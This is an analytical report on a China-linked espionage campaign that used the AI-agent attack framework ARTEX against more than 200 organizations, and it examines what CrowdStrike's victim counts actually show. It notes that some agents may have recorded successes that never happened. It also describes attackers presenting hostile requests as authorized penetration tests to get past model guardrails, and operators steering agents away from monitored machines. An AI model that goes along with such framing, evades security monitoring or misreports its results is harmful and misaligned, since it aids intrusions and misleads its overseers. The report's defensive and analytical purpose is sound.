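# What nine confirmed compromises among more than 200 targets show about the Vapor Panda ARTEX campaign

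## The campaign and how ARTEX works

The Vapor Panda ARTEX campaign is a series of computer intrusions that a China-based espionage group began on 17 October 2026. The group used AI agents, which are language models that plan steps, run tools and act on the results with little human input. It aimed them at foreign ministries, defense and semiconductor companies, telecommunications providers and other organizations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software and tracks hacking groups, made the campaign public on 29 October in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The Hacker News relayed CrowdStrike's two main figures in *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). They were more than 200 organizations targeted over 11 days and nine with confirmed post-exploitation,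 meaning an intruder's activity after getting in.

The campaign targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days, which looks like a very wide reach for one group. CrowdStrike could confirm nine compromises, fewer than one in twenty of the targets, but it gave the news site CyberScoop a far higher estimate of probable compromises, as Kapko reported in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026). The figures alone therefore don't establish that AI agents attack a great many organizations and mostly fail, though that may be right. Working out how widely campaigns of this kind reach and how often they succeed has to start with the attackers and their software.

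### Vapor Panda

Each security company has its own scheme for naming the hacking groups it tracks. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it links to China. According to The Hacker News, CrowdStrike first identified Vapor Panda in February 2021 and formerly called it VexatiousTemper. The Hacker News also reports that the group overlaps with Earth Estries, a name from the security company Trend Micro. The two names may not cover exactly the same activity, because each company builds its picture of a group from the intrusions it sees, so a victim count for Earth Estries can't be used as one for Vapor Panda.

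CrowdStrike also made the attribution to China. Bot Mutiny pointed out in *CrowdStrike* (2026) that neither CrowdStrike nor BleepingComputer, a news site that covered the findings, cited confirmation from a government or a victim. The attribution therefore rests on one company's evidence, though that is no reason to think it wrong.

Before October the group mostly targeted governments, think tanks and the energy sector, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German summary of CrowdStrike's findings. In the new campaign it still targeted governments and think tanks, but added American companies in semiconductors, defense, pharmaceuticals, nuclear technology and finance, as well as telecommunications providers on three continents. CrowdStrike had not previously seen the group use AI tools, according to Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

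CrowdStrike thinks the list is longer because the agents let a small team pursue more targets within what it calls the group's "established access-development mission", not because the group received new orders. Access development means gaining footholds in networks and keeping them for later use. Adam Meyers, who heads the company's work on hostile groups, told Kapko that the targets tend to lie in sectors and regions "that Beijing considers economically or politically important".

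How to measure a campaign's success depends on the group's mission. A criminal gang seeking ransom can add up the money it collects. A group that collects footholds for a government may value one hidden backdoor in a foreign ministry more than a dozen in ordinary companies, and may not use it for months. Counting compromised organizations doesn't capture these differences in value.

### Where ARTEX came from and where it went

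ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which testers attack an organization's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do. In *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), Cisco Talos traced the framework to a developer with the pseudonym Autumn-27, who published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 for authorized testing. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, Greig (2026) put the release in August. Whichever date is right, Vapor Panda was using ARTEX against real targets within three and a half months of its release.

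Other attackers used ARTEX before Vapor Panda did. On 7 October CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), about a campaign in which intruders took data from South Korean financial institutions. A day later ARTEX's developer, whom press reports identify as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, posted a statement that malicious actors had abused the tool. According to Greig, the developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with it and eventually removed the code. The removal came in October, the month Vapor Panda's campaign began.

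The removal of ARTEX made little difference to supply. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were offering the framework for anyone to download, and at least one Chinese company sells access to a version of it. In December researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX consoles (the pages from which users run the framework) exposed to the internet. About 90 percent of these, 7,596, had first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). However, the researchers counted by IP address. One person can run several consoles, and some users may be testers with permission. The count is therefore good evidence that the framework spread after its withdrawal, but not of how many attacks followed.

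Vapor Panda is one of many ARTEX users. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six other groups, including Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon, that used the framework to speed up work they already did, such as mapping networks and attacking passwords. CrowdStrike told Kapko that Vapor Panda's campaign was separate from Storm-0940's. The figures of more than 200 targets and nine confirmed compromises cover only Vapor Panda's activity through a single controller, the server from which an operator runs ARTEX and its agents.

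### How ARTEX divides the work

A language model on its own only produces text. To break into a system, it needs surrounding software, which engineers call a harness, to turn that text into commands, run them and feed back the results. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Meyers compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to its body, frame and wheels. ARTEX is a harness that can work with many different models.

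What it adds beyond a simple harness is a division of labor. Cisco Talos described the general design, and CrowdStrike saw the same arrangement in Vapor Panda's hands, with a main agent on top. An attack on one organization goes roughly like this:

1. The operator, the human in charge, enters a target and an objective.
2. The main agent hands the objective to planner agents, which break it into tasks, for example listing the servers that the target exposes to the internet.
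3. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools, most of them long familiar to testers and intruders alike.
4. The framework records the results in a shared graph of facts, findings and goals.
5. The planner agents set new tasks on the strength of what the graph now holds. If a route has failed, they plan a different one.

The graph is a web of linked entries recording, for example, that a server exists, that an account can log in to it, that a password fits the account, and that all of this serves the goal. A language model can work with only so much text at a time, and a long intrusion produces far more than that. Because the graph is stored outside the model, no single agent has to hold everything, and agents can use one another's discoveries. For example, if one worker agent finds a password in a mailbox, another that is testing the organization's remote-access system can try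 it without a human passing it along.

The last step on the list separates this from an ordinary automatic scanner, which runs through its checks and stops. KIberblick reported that Vapor Panda's agents tried web applications, cloud services, mail and remote access in parallel, and changed course when one of them failed. The planner agents could therefore use what a failed attempt revealed to continue the attack on an organization.

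Microsoft found that ARTEX relies on existing tools and techniques and by default does nothing to hide its activity, as Greig reported in a later article, *Microsoft* (2026). It sends many different kinds of requests in a short time, which defenders can notice. According to Cisco Talos, ARTEX does not include software for controlling machines that intruders have taken over, and users add their own. Vapor Panda installed BloodAlchemy, a backdoor that lets intruders return at will and is descended from an older program called ShadowPad.

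The group mainly used DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name, together with a commercial subscription model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The FBI found that DeepSeek's models were dominant in the ARTEX installations that investigators have tied to attackers. Greig quotes the bureau's reasons as capability, low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Because ARTEX was built for permitted testing, attackers can use it to present their requests as part of a permitted test, and the model cannot easily check whether anyone gave permission. The FBI was describing attackers in general, so it is only a reasonable guess that Vapor Panda chose DeepSeek for the same reasons.

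### What the operator still decided

CrowdStrike could see how the campaign worked because the controller sometimes exposed its own files, including transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts contain instructions in Chinese, marked as human input, that show where a person stepped in.

The operator told the agents to write web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server, and to extract network administrators' passwords. The operator also had them find out which machines had endpoint sensors, security software that records activity on a computer and reports it to a vendor. According to KIberblick, the operator directed them to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's sensor and concentrate on those. A person made this fairly sophisticated tactical decision, which may have limited how much of the campaign CrowdStrike could see.

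The agents did much on their own between such interventions. According to CrowdStrike, the agent at one pharmaceutical company combined two known kinds of flaw to reach the company's cloud systems, then escalated its access to an administrator account for the whole enterprise. Most of the labor in a conventional intrusion is this kind of work, in which someone has to try things, read the output and try again.

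Cisco Talos wrote that ARTEX needs relatively little operator input after a task begins. The transcripts are compatible with that, though the qualifier "after a task begins" is important. The human chose the organizations, set the goals and redirected the work at decision points, while the agents found the routes. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) described one operator directing a hierarchy of agents. That is a fair description of the structure, but there may have been more than one operator. CrowdStrike observed one controller but wrote of "a small team", and several people can take turns at one server. Because the number of people involved is unknown, we can't calculate how many of the 200 organizations each person handled.

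### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion passes through stages, and an organization can drop out of the sequence at any of them.

1. In targeting, the operator picks an organization and a purpose. An organization counts as targeted once someone has aimed hostile activity at it, whether or not anyone gets in.
2. In scanning, the intruder looks for ways in, by listing the organization's servers, the software they run and the accounts that might exist on them.
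3. Initial access is the first foothold. It may come through a flaw in a server, a stolen key or a guessed password. Password spraying, which means trying a few common or stolen passwords against many accounts, is an attempt at this stage and often fails.
4. Post-exploitation is everything the intruder does from there: installing a backdoor, exploring the network, taking data.

CrowdStrike could confirm the last stage of the attack at only nine of the more than 200 organizations it counts as targets. At some of the others, the attack may never have got past the early stages.

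The attack on a Greek government body, which Zorz recounts in CrowdStrike's words, shows the sequence in a real case. The operator chose the target and supplied a 2022 copy of the directory from the organization's mail server, which contained authentication keys. Apparently nobody had changed the keys in the four years since. Having them gave the agent less need to scan for a weakness. It gained initial access by using the keys to forge an administrator's credentials. Post-exploitation began when it read the mailboxes. In one user's sent mail, it found settings for the organization's virtual private network, the encrypted connection through which staff work from outside. The operator supplied a matching key, which the operator said came from an email leak in May 2024. With both the settings and the key, the agent reached the internal network.

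This intrusion depended on two earlier leaks as well as AI. The leaks supplied the credentials, and the Greek body had apparently left the older ones valid. The agent used an old leaked file to log in, then used that login to find a way inside. A patient human could have done the same, but one with many other ministries to work through might never have got round to it.

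## Check what each figure counts

CrowdStrike gave five main figures for the campaign, and they describe different stages of an intrusion. Only one, the count of nine organizations with confirmed post-exploitation, shows that the attackers got in.

| Figure | What CrowdStrike counted | Stage | Did the attackers get in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 | Distinct organizations targeted | Targeting, and for some of them later stages | Unpublished for most |
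| At least 14 | Countries in which the group had targets | Targeting or attempted access | The figure has no bearing on this |
| 19 | American organizations in one engagement | Targeting | Unpublished for the group as a whole |
| At least 12 | Additional organizations that faced password spraying or credential scanning | Scanning and attempted initial access | Unpublished |
| Nine | Organizations with confirmed post-exploitation | Post-exploitation | Yes |

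### Organizations, countries and engagements

The largest figure, from The Hacker News, is more than 200 distinct organizations, so ten attempts on one ministry would count once. But ministries of the same government seem to count separately. In one European country, which CrowdStrike did not name, the group targeted the foreign ministry, the presidency and the prime minister's office, along with defense, justice, finance and intelligence bodies. Those probably make up at least seven of the 200. Government bodies often share mail systems or networks, so the 200 organizations may have used fewer than 200 separate systems.

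The figure of 14 countries may cover only attempted break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) gives it as the number of countries at which one controller aimed "exploitation activity", meaning attempts to use a weakness to get in. KIberblick applies the figure to all of the 200 targets. If Bot Mutiny's version is closer to what CrowdStrike meant, the targets could lie in more than 14 countries, because the agents may not have attacked all of them yet. Under either reading, the figure is a minimum. It measures geographic spread, so a country counts the same whether the attack there failed at a login page or ended with control of a whole network.

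Bot Mutiny reports that the 19 American organizations all belonged to one engagement. In ordinary penetration testing, an engagement is one job for one client, but CrowdStrike seems to mean one batch of work on the controller, which, according to Trent, ran several tasks at once. The group also targeted American think tanks and telecommunications providers, so the 19 are not all of its American targets. Some of the 19 may be among the nine confirmed compromises, so we can't add the 19, the nine and the 12 to get a total of known cases.

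### Attempts and break-ins

CrowdStrike saw attempts to break into at least 12 organizations, including American think tanks and European government bodies. The attackers used password spraying and credential scanning, which is a search for usable logins and keys. The Hacker News calls these organizations "additional", so they aren't counted among the nine confirmed compromises. The published accounts don't report whether any of the passwords worked.

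Password spraying alone doesn't show what stage an attack had reached, because it was also reported among the nine. According to The Hacker News, the group installed the BloodAlchemy backdoor there, then sprayed credentials, scanned the network and explored it. An intruder already inside an organization can try passwords against more accounts to get deeper into it. The 12 and the nine may therefore have faced the same technique at different points in an attack.

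KIberblick describes the nine most plainly, as organizations with activity after a successful break-in. The intruders therefore gained initial access to all nine, but how much harm each organization suffered after that is less clear. The Hacker News lists activities at the nine that prepare for espionage, but doesn't list data theft. The intruders certainly went further in some cases, as when the agent read mailboxes at the Greek government body, but we can't assume that they took documents from all nine.

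### About 180 organizations without an outcome

Subtracting the nine and the 12 from 200 leaves roughly 180 organizations. The, figure is approximate because CrowdStrike wrote "more than 200" and "at least 12". Nearly all of these organizations have no published outcome, and most have no published description of what the agents did. The 12 are only slightly better documented, because we know the kind of attempt but not its result.

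The 180 may include targets that repelled the agents, targets the agents entered without leaving strong enough evidence for CrowdStrike to confirm the intrusion, and targets they hardly touched. Counting all 180 as failures would therefore be a mistake.

The last possibility depends on what CrowdStrike means by a target. Bot Mutiny reports that the controller exposed "target files" as well as tools and transcripts. If CrowdStrike took some of its 200 names from such files, it could have counted organizations that an operator had listed but no agent ever sent a request to. That would be looser than the usual meaning, which requires some hostile activity.

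None of the coverage explains how CrowdStrike decided which organizations to include in the count, so I would not put much weight on the verbs used, even though they suggest real activity. Zorz writes that the group attacked more than 200 organizations, and The Hacker News writes that it used ARTEX against them. CrowdStrike's one-line summary of its report also uses the word "attack", but only for "multiple high-value targets" and not for all 200.

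At the other extreme, the planner agents in one intrusion consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens by themselves. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that a language model reads. Agents reread much of the same material at each step, so much of that total is repetition, but it still means the attack was long and persistent. CrowdStrike inferred that the whole operation used far more, which is surely right, but one heavy case doesn't show what a typical one looked like. This organization and one that received a single scan would each count as one of the more than 200 targets.

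### Which victims are among the nine?

Accounts of CrowdStrike's report describe seven organizations that the group entered or probably entered:

- two Latin American foreign ministries, where Bot Mutiny reports "extensive intrusions";
- a third foreign ministry, which CrowdStrike thought the group had "likely" compromised;
- an interior ministry in the Middle East;
- the Greek government body whose mailboxes the agent read;
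- the pharmaceutical company where the agent reached an administrator account for the whole enterprise;
- a second pharmaceutical company, where KIberblick reports that the agent found a management service that required no login and gained full control of containers, the isolated packages in which the company ran its software.

None of the coverage establishes that the nine are these seven plus two that CrowdStrike chose not to describe, although the numbers are consistent with that.

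There is a good argument for including six of the seven in the count of confirmed compromises. Reading mail, taking over an administrator's account and controlling a company's containers all ordinarily count as post-exploitation. CrowdStrike had transcripts of the agents' work, and if it was counting organizations with confirmed post-exploitation, it would be odd to leave out its best examples. The third foreign ministry was only a "likely" compromise, so it should not be in the count unless CrowdStrike later became more certain.

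Even the six are uncertain, because it isn't clear which organizations had the backdoor. Zorz and Bot Mutiny both describe the nine as organizations where the group deployed BloodAlchemy, but the descriptions of the Greek and pharmaceutical intrusions don't mention it. An intruder who can forge an administrator's credentials can read mail without installing a backdoor. Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026), a Prague security company's retelling of the findings, reports the backdoor only at government organizations in Latin America and the Middle East.

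If the nine are only the organizations with the backdoor, and the Greek body and the two pharmaceutical companies had none, then those three are additional and the group is known to have entered 12 organizations. (These would be unrelated to the 12 that faced password spraying.) But CrowdStrike may instead have been listing the kinds of activity it found across the nine, without meaning that all nine had the backdoor. Trent's summary can be read that way, and all six would then fit within the nine. This reading seems more natural to me, mainly because the other would mean that CrowdStrike left well-documented intrusions out of its headline count.

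### The 70 percent figure

In December, Trent cited "press comments" for a much larger estimate of success, with roughly 70 percent of the targets showing confirmed or moderate-confidence evidence of intrusion. He didn't name the publication, but the comments are almost certainly those in Kapko's CyberScoop article of 30 October. That article contains the 70 percent figure and two other details that Trent gives in the same sentence, requests as often as every ten seconds and more than 1,500 commands an hour.

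Kapko wrote that CrowdStrike had given CyberScoop a figure of about 70 percent, which covered targets that were "confirmed compromised" as well as those with "evidence indicating moderate confidence of a successful intrusion". Those phrases are Kapko's, and we don't know exactly what CrowdStrike said. He quoted Adam Meyers directly elsewhere in the article, but for this figure he gave neither a quotation nor a speaker. KIberblick and Bot Mutiny, which both summarized the written report in some detail, give the nine and the 12 but not the 70 percent.

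Seventy percent of 200 is 140. If the nine are all the confirmed cases, about 131 of the 140 would have to be moderate-confidence cases. In intelligence writing, "moderate confidence" usually means that the evidence is credible and the conclusion plausible, but that analysts lack the corroboration for a firmer judgment. They may well be right about most such cases, but they can still be wrong about many, particularly if the same weak kind of evidence supports them all.

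The 70 percent and the nine can both be true. CrowdStrike may have had signs of entry at about 140 organizations but proof of later activity at only nine. The two figures may also refer to different stages. A "successful intrusion" could mean only initial access, such as a password that worked or a web shell that an agent placed on a server, while post-exploitation requires the intruder to have done something with that access. Meyers told Kapko that it costs the attackers very little to exploit systems across 200 targets and leave a web shell on them. He didn't say that this had happened at 140 organizations, but a campaign like that would produce many more footholds than developed intrusions. It would also suit a group whose mission is to collect access for later.

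The 70 percent could also refer to a group smaller than the 200, such as the targets for which CrowdStrike had evidence of an outcome. If those were only the nine and the 12, for example, 70 percent would be about 15 organizations. Nothing in Kapko's article suggests such a restriction, and he plainly understood the figure to cover all the targets, but we can't rule it out because we have only a paraphrase.

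Timing explains much less of the difference. The article appeared one day after the report, while the campaign was still going on. CrowdStrike may have worked through more transcripts in the meantime, but that alone is unlikely to have raised the number from nine to 140.

There is reason to be wary of the higher figure. If CrowdStrike believed the group had probably entered 140 organizations, including foreign ministries and defense companies, that would probably be the main finding of its report and appear in every summary. The summaries instead mention only one "likely" compromise, at the third foreign ministry.

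Kapko also reported that CrowdStrike had counted 126 attacks by hostile AI agents so far in October, apparently from all groups. That is fewer than the 140 organizations Vapor Panda alone is supposed to have compromised in the second half of the month. CrowdStrike presumably defines "attack" differently, perhaps as an incident on a customer's systems or a whole series of intrusions. If so, the two figures are compatible, but most of the 140 can't be incidents of the kind CrowdStrike normally includes in its monthly count.

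The 70 percent estimate is worth taking seriously because it comes from the company with the best view of the campaign, but it was relayed secondhand, without an explanation of how the company arrived at it. It is a good reason not to treat the nine confirmed compromises as the total, but it isn't good evidence that the total was 140.

### How the coverage changed the figures

The headline on Kapko's article nevertheless states that the group used an AI tool "to compromise 140 sensitive targets in 11 days". His opening sentence repeats the claim and attributes it to CrowdStrike. The qualification about moderate confidence comes two paragraphs later, and the article doesn't mention the nine confirmed compromises. Someone who read only this CyberScoop article would think that the campaign mostly succeeded. The Hacker News reported the nine confirmed cases in an article published the same day,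 and its readers might well think that the campaign mostly failed if they saw no other coverage.

The count grew again in *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), an article from the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews. The body of the article cites CyberScoop and says that the hackers had broken into about 140 organizations or left evidence suggesting that they had. But the summary under the headline says they used AI to break into more than 200. Within two days of CrowdStrike's report, a reader could have seen the number of organizations penetrated given as nine, about 140 or more than 200.

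Red Code's changes are smaller. It turned confirmed post-exploitation at nine organizations into "at least nine confirmed compromises". This is defensible, because an intruder has to compromise an organization before doing anything inside it, and there may well be more than nine. The word "confirmed" is important, because shortening the phrase further to "nine compromised" would turn a minimum into a total and suggest that the other organizations were not compromised. Red Code also listed telecommunications providers in the United States and Belgium as victims, whereas The Hacker News lists them as targets and does not indicate that anyone got into them.

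Some wording makes the campaign look less successful than it was. The Hacker News listed the two Latin American foreign ministries and the Middle Eastern interior ministry as "notable targets", although CrowdStrike reported that the group had compromised all three. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) uses the phrase "follow-on activity at nine organizations". Specialists will understand that this activity followed a break-in, but general readers could easily mistake it for further scanning.

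CrowdStrike's figures cover the 11 days from 17 October to about the 27th, so none of them include organizations that the group first attacked later. EconoTimes also wrote that the operation "ran for 11 days", which implies that it had ended, but Kapko reported on 30 October that it was still active.

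## Check how the figures were gathered and what they miss

CrowdStrike's evidence on Vapor Panda's campaign came from Falcon, the endpoint sensor it sells, and from the controller the operator used to run ARTEX. Falcon records what happens on a victim's machine only if the victim is a CrowdStrike customer. The controller's files also cover non-customers, but they are the attackers' own records and can be wrong.

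### The sensors

Falcon records programs, commands and network connections on each computer where a customer has installed it. CrowdStrike's OverWatch team searches these records for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. According to Bot Mutiny, OverWatch saw attacks coming from a single ARTEX controller from 17 October onward.

Sensors are much better at recording break-ins than failed attempts. If an agent runs a command on a customer's server, the sensor there records it. But failed password guesses against the customer's cloud mail service cause no activity on the customer's computers for a sensor to record. The mail provider's logs may show the guesses, but CrowdStrike won't see them unless it monitors those logs too.

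CrowdStrike's sensors collect no data from organizations that aren't customers. Hackers could steal the whole mail archive of a foreign ministry that used another company's software, and CrowdStrike would receive no record of it. Knowing how many of the targets were customers would help a great deal, but none of the published figures separates them from the rest.

### The exposed controller

The controller intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, target files and agent transcripts, which let CrowdStrike follow attacks on organizations that may never have bought its products. In the Greek case, for example, CrowdStrike could report where the operator said one of the keys came from. That detail almost certainly came from a transcript, because a sensor inside the Greek network might have recorded the login but not the operator's explanation.

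For a target that wasn't a customer, a transcript can show what the operator ordered, which commands the agents ran and what the target's systems sent back, but not whether the defenders later noticed and removed the intruders or whether the group came back through a different server.

It isn't clear what evidence CrowdStrike required to call a compromise confirmed. If it required sensor records, the nine are all customers, and the count leaves out every non-customer the group breached. If transcripts were enough, the nine could include any organization whose intrusion happened to appear in the exposed files. The Greek case suggests transcripts were enough, though the Greek body may not be among the nine.

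### Errors in both directions

Most of the known problems make the count of nine too low. The count of more than 200 could be wrong in either direction.

| Source of error | Effect on the nine | Effect on the "more than 200" |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike published about two days after the 11 days ended | Too low | Later targets are missing |
| Non-customers, and some customers' machines, have no CrowdStrike sensor | Too low | Small, if the controller's files name the target |
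| The controller exposed its files only some of the time | Too low | Too low |
| Vapor Panda may have used other controllers | Too low | Too low |
| Agents may have recorded successes that never happened | Too high | Small |
| Target files may name organizations that no agent attacked | None | Too high |

The surest reason to expect more than nine compromises is that the campaign was still active when Kapko wrote about it, a day after CrowdStrike's report. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, so the agents probably weren't the main cause of delay in confirming compromises. Even an attack that began on the last of the 11 days could have succeeded before CrowdStrike's report came out. But investigators usually need more than a few hours to find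 and confirm an intrusion, and attackers may wait before they use their access.

Zorz also describes another campaign, in which the attackers paused for two weeks after breaking in. The security company Kaspersky found that Chinese-speaking operators had broken into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, explored for about a day and then gone quiet. When they returned with an AI agent, they took over the network's administrator accounts within three to four days. Someone who stopped watching after 11 days would have counted the break-in but missed the takeover. Vapor Panda's mission is to collect access for later, so it may well have left some footholds untouched in October, and the nine confirmed compromises would not include them.

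The operator also steered the agents towards machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. Trent says the operator gave this instruction at a global pharmaceutical company, which suggests that the company had the sensor on only some of its machines. The tactic hides later activity better than the intrusion itself, because the agents first have to search the network for unprotected machines. They may have done some of that searching on machines CrowdStrike could see, so the tactic probably removed fewer organizations from the count than it might seem to. At organizations that weren't CrowdStrike customers, it made no difference to what CrowdStrike could record.

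The speed of the attacks makes undercounting less likely. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, as saying that with such speed "you're trading off on stealth". A defender is more likely to notice an agent that sends hundreds of requests in a few minutes than a patient human. This helps only where someone is watching, so it makes the count more complete for CrowdStrike's customers than for everyone else.

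It is hard to estimate how much CrowdStrike missed because the exposure was intermittent. A transcript recovered on the tenth day could still contain everything an agent had done since the first, so CrowdStrike could have missed fewer than half of the attacks even if the controller exposed its files only half the time. It would have missed more if the operator deleted old files or if the exposure stopped during an intrusion. Then CrowdStrike might have a transcript of an agent still trying to get in, with no way to tell that it succeeded an hour later.

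### Can the agents' transcripts be trusted?

Language models sometimes mark a task as finished when it isn't. A web server may return an ordinary-looking page after a failed login, and an agent may take this for success. An agent may also break into a decoy set up to attract intruders and record it as a compromised target. Because ARTEX's agents share their findings, other agents may build on the mistake. The agents will often discover the error when the next step fails, but CrowdStrike would need the later part of the transcript to see that.

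Some claims are much harder to get wrong. In the Greek intrusion, each step depended on the one before, so if the first claim had been false, the later steps would probably have failed. A working backdoor is similarly good evidence, because it has to communicate with the attackers from inside the victim's network.

The transcripts are therefore a bigger problem for the 70 percent estimate than for the nine confirmed compromises. If most of the roughly 140 cases rested on the agents' own claims of access, that would explain why CrowdStrike gave Kapko the higher figure but left it out of its report. This is only a guess, but "moderate confidence" is about right for an agent's uncorroborated claim.

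The agents could have attacked every organization in the target files, so lack of capacity is not a good reason to suspect that some were never attacked. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that ARTEX could exceed 1,500 commands an hour. A controller that kept up that rate for 11 days would run 396,000 commands, or nearly 2,000 for each of 200 targets. Even at a tenth of the rate, it would run almost 200 for each. The operator may still have had the agents spend most of their time on a few targets.

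### The breaches at American agencies

The number of known and suspected ARTEX victims grew after CrowdStrike's report. On 25 November Greig relayed reports that attackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images and maps, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. On 4 December officials told The New York Times that China-linked hackers were probably responsible and had probably also used ARTEX to breach systems at the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

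The public evidence differs from one agency to the next, as YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026) makes clear:

- ODNI confirmed an intrusion into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyze openly available information. A person familiar with the response said that it had exposed some unclassified data.
- The Agriculture Department acknowledged on 20 November that it had lost the use of its farm payment applications because of a cyber threat. The claim that China-linked hackers were behind it comes from unnamed officials.
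- The FBI has made no public statement about its National Crime Information Center, a nationwide police database. People briefed on the case told CNN that the bureau was investigating an apparent breach.

The five agencies may represent only three separate intrusions, because the reports about the CIA, ODNI and apparently the NGA concern one shared system. Some coverage also makes the intelligence breach sound worse than ODNI confirmed. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) refers to "sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI", which a reader could easily take to include the CIA's secret systems.

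As far as is publicly known, nobody has tied any of these breaches to Vapor Panda. The officials called the hackers China-affiliated without naming a group or saying whether they worked for an intelligence service, the military or a contractor. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials were "quite confident" in that attribution for the intelligence system but considered it only likely for the other two.

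Officials based the attribution on the use of ARTEX, other forensic details and the choice of targets. ARTEX adds little support, because Microsoft has found Chinese and North Korean state groups, as well as criminals, using it. The forensic details could be much stronger evidence, but officials have not published them.

Vapor Panda may still have been involved in the agency breaches. CrowdStrike has distinguished the campaign from the activity of Storm-0940, one of the groups on Microsoft's list, but Vapor Panda could partly overlap with Salt Typhoon or Crystal Typhoon, two other Chinese groups on the list. Even then, the breaches would not belong in CrowdStrike's October figures, because YAC News dates the breaches to November, after the 11 days had ended.

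SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, analyzed a server that the hackers behind the agency breaches appeared to be renting. According to YAC News, the activity on it matched the working day in China. CrowdStrike's transcripts carry timestamps in China Standard Time, so the two companies' findings point to the same part of the world, but not necessarily to the same group. Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines share China's time zone, and many hacking groups in China presumably keep office hours. Nobody appears to have identified SpyCloud's server as the controller that CrowdStrike found, or as Vapor Panda's.

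These breaches show how slowly victims become known. The Agriculture Department took its applications offline two weeks before officials publicly linked the incident to ARTEX. On 6 December, Constantin reported that it was still unclear how significant the breaches were. CrowdStrike's count dates from about two days after the period it covers.

Later information can also make a count smaller. In August the Justice Department corrected an announcement about a Chinese hacking contractor's tools to say that hackers had used them to target the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached either. If a department with its own investigators can confuse targets with victims, early figures from anyone else deserve some caution.

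The number of compromises depends on what counts as a victim. In another ARTEX case, according to the FBI, attackers who compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service gained access to more than 2,250 "downstream tenants", which are customers' separate accounts within a shared service. That could count as one compromise or as thousands. Vapor Panda targeted telecommunications providers, whose networks carry other organizations' traffic, so a break-in at one provider could expose many organizations that aren't among the more than 200 targets.

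### One controller among more than 1,600 consoles

Vapor Panda's controller was a very small part of ARTEX's total use. The FBI wrote that researchers had identified more than 1,600 publicly exposed ARTEX consoles by early November, and that the true number was probably much higher because firewalls and private networks hide others. If each console represents one installation, a single controller is less than 0.1% of the exposed consoles alone. By December, researchers had counted more than 8,000.

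Many of these consoles may belong to legitimate testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gave a slightly lower count of over 1,400 on 9 November, and reported that at least a tenth of the installations were used alongside other malicious tools. That is at least 140 installations. The number of hostile ones could be lower, because testers use some of the same tools as criminals, or higher, because attackers may run ARTEX without any other tool that a scan can detect. If it were roughly 140, Vapor Panda's controller would be less than one percent of the total.

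Multiplying 140 controllers by 200 targets doesn't give a reliable count of the organizations ARTEX users have attacked. An internet scan can find a controller, but it can't show how many organizations the owner has attacked, if any. CrowdStrike wrote about Vapor Panda's controller because the group is state-linked and its campaign was unusually large, and could do so in detail because the controller leaked its files. A typical ARTEX user probably attacks far fewer organizations, though a more careful group could run a larger campaign without outsiders learning of it.

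### Has anyone else confirmed CrowdStrike's account?

No government or victim is known to have publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's account of the campaign. Bot Mutiny found no such confirmation in early November, and the official statements since then concern the American agencies. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI gave the attacks on South Korean financial institutions and ConnectWise's customers as examples of notable ARTEX campaigns, but did not include Vapor Panda's among them.

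This silence is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's account. Foreign ministries have good reasons not to announce that a foreign intelligence service has read their mail, and some may not know. CrowdStrike also withheld the names of most victims, so journalists can't ask them. Some victims of other ARTEX attacks have come forward, including the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which warns organizations about security flaws. It said attackers had used ARTEX against its network in September.

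The many articles about Vapor Panda don't help much either, because nearly all of them repeat CrowdStrike's findings. In *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools*, a post for the internet-scanning company Censys, Lake (2026) argued that ARTEX exposes the limits of secondhand threat intelligence and that direct scanning is essential. Censys sells such scanning, but the point about secondhand reports applies here. Scanning could help verify that the controller existed, but checking the nine compromises would require records from the victims' own networks. The Greek government may be in the best position to provide them, because CrowdStrike named the country and described the route in enough detail for Greek investigators to look for the forged administrator login in the mail server's logs.

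## Calculate the possible success rates

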